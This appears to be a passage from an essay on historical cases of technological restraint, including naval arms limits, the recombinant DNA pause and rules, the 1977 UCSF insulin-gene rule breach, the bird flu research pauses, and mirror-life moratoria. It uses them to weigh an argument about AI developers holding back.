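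This was a real sacrifice by the United States, which was rich enough to outbuild both of its rivals, though Congress didn't want to pay for it. The Americans were also reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams, so they knew how small a share Tokyo would accept. Inspections weren't necessary, because battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreign naval officers can often see. Several navies cheated a little on the weight of their ships, and competition shifted to cruisers, which the treaty hardly limited. But the limits on battleships held for about 14 years.

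The treaty ended because Japan's aims changed. Nationalist officers had always thought the ratio humiliating, and they gained power after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, so its rivals had fair warning. It then built the *Yamato*, which was almost twice the treaty's size limit for a battleship, and hid the work so well that American intelligence badly underestimated the ship's size.

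An agreement on AI might be harder to check than one on battleships or bomb tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear activities are easier to monitor from outside and involve less of the civilian economy. They also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, while nobody can see a similar limit to the value of better AI. A government that held back on AI might therefore find out about cheating later than Truman would have, and lose more from each month of delay. York's argument for waiting relied on the Soviet test of August 1953, which would have warned the Americans more than two years before the Soviets had a true hydrogen bomb. Nobody knows whether a secret AI project would give its rivals a comparable warning.

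## When scientists have held back their own work

Biologists have several times agreed to stop research they thought might be too dangerous, and nearly all of them kept to the agreement. So premise 6 of the responsible-developer argument, that no agreement to hold back is available, isn't true of rivals in general. Competing scientists do have some advantages over hostile states, because most depend on the same few funders and journals, and they hear a lot of gossip about one another's laboratories. But they have mostly given up work for months rather than decades, and one laboratory broke the rules when the potential reward was largest.

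### Recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, described a planned experiment to a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her supervisor, Paul Berg, wanted to join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and put the result into bacteria. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, was alarmed because the monkey virus could cause tumours in laboratory animals and bacteria might copy and spread its genes. He telephoned Berg to object, and Berg dropped the experiment.

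Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on its hazards, and the committee met in April 1974. According to Issues in Science and Technology, committee member David Baltimore recalled that there were some experiments most of them didn't want anyone to do. In July the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off those experiments until somebody had assessed the danger.

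The committee had no power to enforce the pause, but scientists observed it. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* found no known violation. Companies stopped too. Irving Johnson, who ran research at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalled that his organisation halted its work. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed. But a scientist who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have had trouble publishing it, and so had little reason to do it.

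In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the pause. Sixty came from outside the United States, and 16 were reporters who had agreed to file nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists voted to replace the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to keep deferring the most worrying experiments. Some precautions were physical, such as special ventilation, and others were biological. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and would carry genes into them on small rings of DNA, called plasmids, that were unlikely to spread to other bacteria.

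The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the Asilomar proposals into official guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only scientists who took federal money, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. Companies generally followed them too.

The feared accidents didn't happen, and biologists found that bacteria already exchange genes in nature. By 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped raise the alarm, was complaining that the NIH was too slow to relax the rules. By about 1982 little was left of them except oversight by local institutions. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. He gives this estimate in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the episode. Fredrickson thought the early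 restrictions had made it harder to find out how large the risks were. Anyone who holds back dangerous research has this problem, because the experiments they stop may include the ones that would show whether it is safe.

The scientists all paused together, so none of them fell behind the others in making discoveries, and each lost less than if the others had carried on. A developer who says that holding back would let a rival win usually assumes it would have to hold back alone.

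### Who was missing from Asilomar

Most of the scientists at Asilomar were molecular biologists, many of whom wanted to use the new technique. The organisers confined the discussion to accidents. They left out the ethics of altering human genes. They also left out biological weapons, though the Soviet Union was then secretly taking up genetic engineering to develop them. Even Walters, who admires the meeting, concedes that the guest list was narrow and the proceedings were semi-private.

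Outsiders soon insisted on a say in the research. On the evening in June 1976 when the NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city stopped some of it while a board of residents studied the issue. The board met twice a week that autumn and heard scientists defend their plans. In February 1977 the city let the research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's, including regular inspections. Several other university towns held similar debates. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the public scrutiny evidently didn't drive researchers away.

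An article by historians in Issues in Science and Technology concludes that the biologists' self-policing was only a small part of how Americans came to govern recombinant DNA. That seems right, and the threat of something worse from Congress also helped the scientists to police themselves. Members of Congress introduced about 16 bills on recombinant DNA within a few years. According to Cook-Deegan, Fredrickson thought that scientists who disliked the NIH's committee should see what Congress had in mind. The scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none became law.

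Inviting a wider range of people might not have produced more caution. Residents of Cambridge wanted tighter rules, but Johnson says that experts on infectious disease and containment, along with practical experience, later helped to loosen them. The organisers' narrow choice of questions was a more serious fault than the strictness of their answers. Researchers can be scrupulous about the danger they choose to discuss and still leave out the most important one.

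### The race for the insulin gene

Within a year, competition to produce human insulin put the NIH guidelines to a hard test. People with diabetes were injecting insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions, and a bacterium with the human insulin gene might provide a better supply. Several teams were competing to copy the gene, starting with the version found in rats. They included William Rutter and Howard Goodman's laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, and a team at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, which worked with Genentech, a small company that Boyer had helped to found. All of them wanted to be early, though a paper in the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) argues that "race" is a slightly misleading word because their goals and strategies differed.

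Under the guidelines, the NIH director had to certify a plasmid before anyone could use it. The UCSF scientists wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that worked better than the certified ones.

| Date in 1977 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | The NIH's committee provisionally approves pBR322 but wants more data before the director certifies it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, hears by telephone that it has approval and starts work. |
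| 4 February | Ullrich and his colleagues learn that the director hasn't certified the plasmid. They make no new clones but keep studying the ones they have. |
| Early March | Ullrich confirms that he has the rat insulin gene. |
| 9–15 March | Goodman discusses the discovery with Eli Lilly and Genentech. |
| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria, by his account. |
| 18 April | The NIH certifies another plasmid, pMB9. |
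| 9 May | The laboratory submits a paper to *Science* saying that it used pMB9. |
| 23 May | UCSF announces the discovery at a press conference and doesn't mention the breach. |
| 7 July | The NIH certifies pBR322. |
| 30 September | A reporter for *Science* reveals the breach. |

Ullrich said he hadn't known that approval and certification were different. He had been in the United States for only six months, and Cook-Deegan finds the mistake believable. Another UCSF researcher, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake, and the NIH's small, overworked office often relayed even formal decisions by telephone. But the mistake can't explain what the laboratory did after 4 February, and the university's own safety committee reported that it had found no satisfactory explanation.

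Rutter did informally tell the NIH's deputy director in March. He later testified that he called "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". He and Goodman didn't tell their university's safety committee, whose chairman heard rumours from a technician in May. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently found out only in September, when the reporter called.

By then, other scientists in the field had grown suspicious. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that they were asking how the UCSF group had finished so quickly under such strict rules when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer. The Senate held a hearing in November. UCSF and the NIH investigated, but neither punished anyone.

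More came out in the 1990s, when the University of California sued Eli Lilly over its insulin patents. The trial judge found that the laboratory had kept purified DNA from the forbidden experiments and used it for the data in the *Science* paper. Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed the DNA. But in March 1977 they had sent each other registered letters saying they had chosen to keep it, because any hypothetical danger didn't lie in the DNA itself. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech that month read, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge didn't believe their testimony, or Rutter's earlier statement to the Senate that commercial interests hadn't driven the work with the plasmid.

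The main expert witness against the university was Gilbert, who had led the rival team at Harvard, which might be a reason to doubt him. But Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches Gilbert found between the two data sets was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The judge ruled that the university couldn't enforce its patents, partly because it might not have been first if it had obeyed the same rules as its competitors. On appeal, the Federal Circuit said in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997) that the uncertified plasmid "appears to have been used", but that a breach of safety guidelines had no bearing on whether an invention deserved a patent. The university lost the case on other grounds. Twenty years after the breach, the breach itself had caused the university some embarrassment and taken up a great deal of its lawyers' time.

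The plasmid put nobody in danger and turned out to be safer than the ones the NIH had already certified, as its designers had predicted. But the rules were meant to keep a laboratory in a hurry from deciding for itself whether its work was safe. Cook-Deegan contrasts the hour-by-hour competition among the laboratories with a committee that met four times a year, and it is easy to see why waiting several months for approval came to seem pointless.

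The rules also affected who made human insulin first. Genentech and its partners did so in 1978, using DNA they had built chemically, which the guidelines restricted less than DNA from human cells. Gilbert's team had to take its attempt to a high-security laboratory in England.

Most scientists obeyed the rules even when they thought them silly. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School called the dangers "imaginary", but members of his laboratory told investigators that he had always followed the guidelines. The NIH still froze his recombinant DNA work for five months over missing paperwork, a heavier penalty than anyone at UCSF received. Only one deliberate violation brought severe punishment. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval. He gave up his post as head of department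 and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan concludes that research moratoria generally work but that isolated individuals may violate them.

### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered bird flu so that it spread more easily between mammals. Bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The virologists said their work would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic, or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon.

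In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They later extended the pause and ended it in January 2013. They called the research important and safe, and wanted time to explain it to the public and let governments work out rules. The two leading teams gave up less than anyone hoping to catch up, since they already had their results and published them during the pause.

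The US government imposed the next pause. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the government stopped new funding for research likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists with existing grants to pause too. The pause affected about 20 projects at first, and the NIH soon exempted around half. In December 2017 the government replaced the funding pause with case-by-case review, and by early 2019 it had allowed both of the original bird flu teams to resume.

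The two sides never came close to agreeing on the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Both depend on assumptions about how often staff become infected and whether they would infect others, and there have been few relevant accidents to check those assumptions against. A voluntary pause to assess a risk doesn't help much if the assessors then disagree this widely.

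American policy is now much stricter. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that some research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". It bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, with serious consequences for society. An independent board will review borderline proposals. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

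The ban covers only federally funded work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that it was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and that officials will consider how to deal with privately funded research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and that the government should pay for safer laboratories instead. Other countries can still fund the research, and if they do, the United States will have less influence over how carefully scientists do it. This is the worry behind the responsible-developer argument. But the argument also depends on American research making foreign research safer or unnecessary, and it is hard to see why it would.

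### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life uses only one form of each. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, for example. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one or is close to doing so.

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for a halt to any attempt to create mirror bacteria. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, they included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and published a 299-page technical report to support their case. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises their fear that mirror bacteria could evade immune defences and infect people, animals and plants. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the scientists had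 worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and that they believe no one is pursuing mirror bacteria now.

Those authors gave up a goal of their own, which makes their warning more credible. In other ways, restraint is easy here. No laboratory is close to succeeding, so no rival is about to win, and people have identified little commercial value in the organism. Mirror molecules are more useful. BBC Science Focus explains that mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, so they might make good drugs.

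The arguments since 2024 have therefore been mostly about how far researchers may go towards making a mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) records that *Nature* published two articles on the question in September 2025. In one, Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, discussed whether such research should stop. At meetings in Paris, Manchester and the United States, scientists discussed where to set the limit.

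Few of the decisions so far bind anyone. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they wouldn't pay for work aimed at mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, to prepare for stronger government action. The firmest step seems to be the American funding ban of July 2026. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms among the forbidden work, according to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026).

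Governments may have limited time. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life is growing. If it becomes easy, near-universal restraint won't be enough. If 100 laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of never doing so, the chance that none of them ever would is only about 37 per cent. The breach at UCSF did no harm because the danger was imaginary, but a single breach with mirror life could be disastrous.

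### Listing the technologies people gave up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" holds that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, premise 1 of the responsible-developer argument is true of any feasible technology in the very long run. But a delay of decades could still be very valuable, so researchers have looked for cases where people achieved one.

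Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives one of the longer lists of attempts to restrict technologies. The failures include Canada's ban on margarine, which lasted from 1886 to 1949 and owed much to lobbying by dairy farmers, and the American attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s. The more successful cases include restrictions on weather modification as a weapon, lasers designed to blind soldiers, and human cloning. Sandberg does not count two popular examples, the Ottoman ban on printing and the Chinese bans on sea trade, among his well-documented cases, because historians dispute what those bans covered and how much effect they had.

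Sandberg finds that none of the bans he considers was completely effective, but that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hidden places and have strong reasons to. He also thinks bans affect research more than use, since most scientists work openly and want funding and prestige. Laws against recreational drugs, for example, sharply reduced scientific research on them, while criminals kept producing them and invented new ones. This is uncomfortable for anyone who favours restraint, because the laws mainly stopped the people most likely to be careful.

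We can't work out from lists like this how often restraint works. Some entries hardly count as restraint and make it look easier than it is, because few people wanted to clone a human being and nobody could control the weather well enough to use it in war. But there are few records of technologies that people dropped, which can make restraint look much rarer than it is. Suppose people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and gave up 40. If historians know about all 60 but only 10 of the 40, they will find that people gave up 14 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

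AI Impacts, an American research group, has tried to address part of this problem by looking for "resisted technological temptations", cases where people had strong incentives to go ahead and didn't. This excludes technologies nobody wanted, but the search is still biased towards famous cases. A better method, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to take every proposal that a weapons laboratory or research funder considered in a given year and trace what became of each one and why.

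The biology cases are also a selection of well-known ones, and none involved rivals giving up something very valuable for a long time. The temptation was strongest at UCSF, where scientists could expect fame and money from breaking the rules and outsiders were unlikely to notice.

| Case | Rivalry | Value of the work to those holding back | Could others see a breach? | Who enforced it | How long it lasted |
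|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Strong, but everyone stopped together | High, though they expected to resume | Mainly through publication and gossip | Nobody formally | About 7 months |
| US recombinant DNA rules, from 1976 | Strong | High | Poorly | The NIH, through grants, and local committees | Largely gone after about 6 years |
| Rat insulin race at UCSF, 1977 | Very strong | Very high, including possible patents | Poorly; a reporter exposed the breach after 8 months | The NIH and the university, which punished no one | The laboratory broke the rules about 7 months after they came out |
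| Voluntary bird flu pause, 2012–13 | Moderate | High, but the leaders already had their results | Mainly through publication | The researchers themselves | 1 year |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Moderate; foreign teams could continue | High | Fairly well for federally funded work | The US government | Just over 3 years |
| US funding ban, 2026 | Moderate; private and foreign work can continue | High | Fairly well for federally funded work | The US government | Due to start in November 2026 |
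| Mirror life, since 2024 | Weak | Low for organisms, higher for molecules | Unclear | Mostly funders, by refusing money | 2 years so far |
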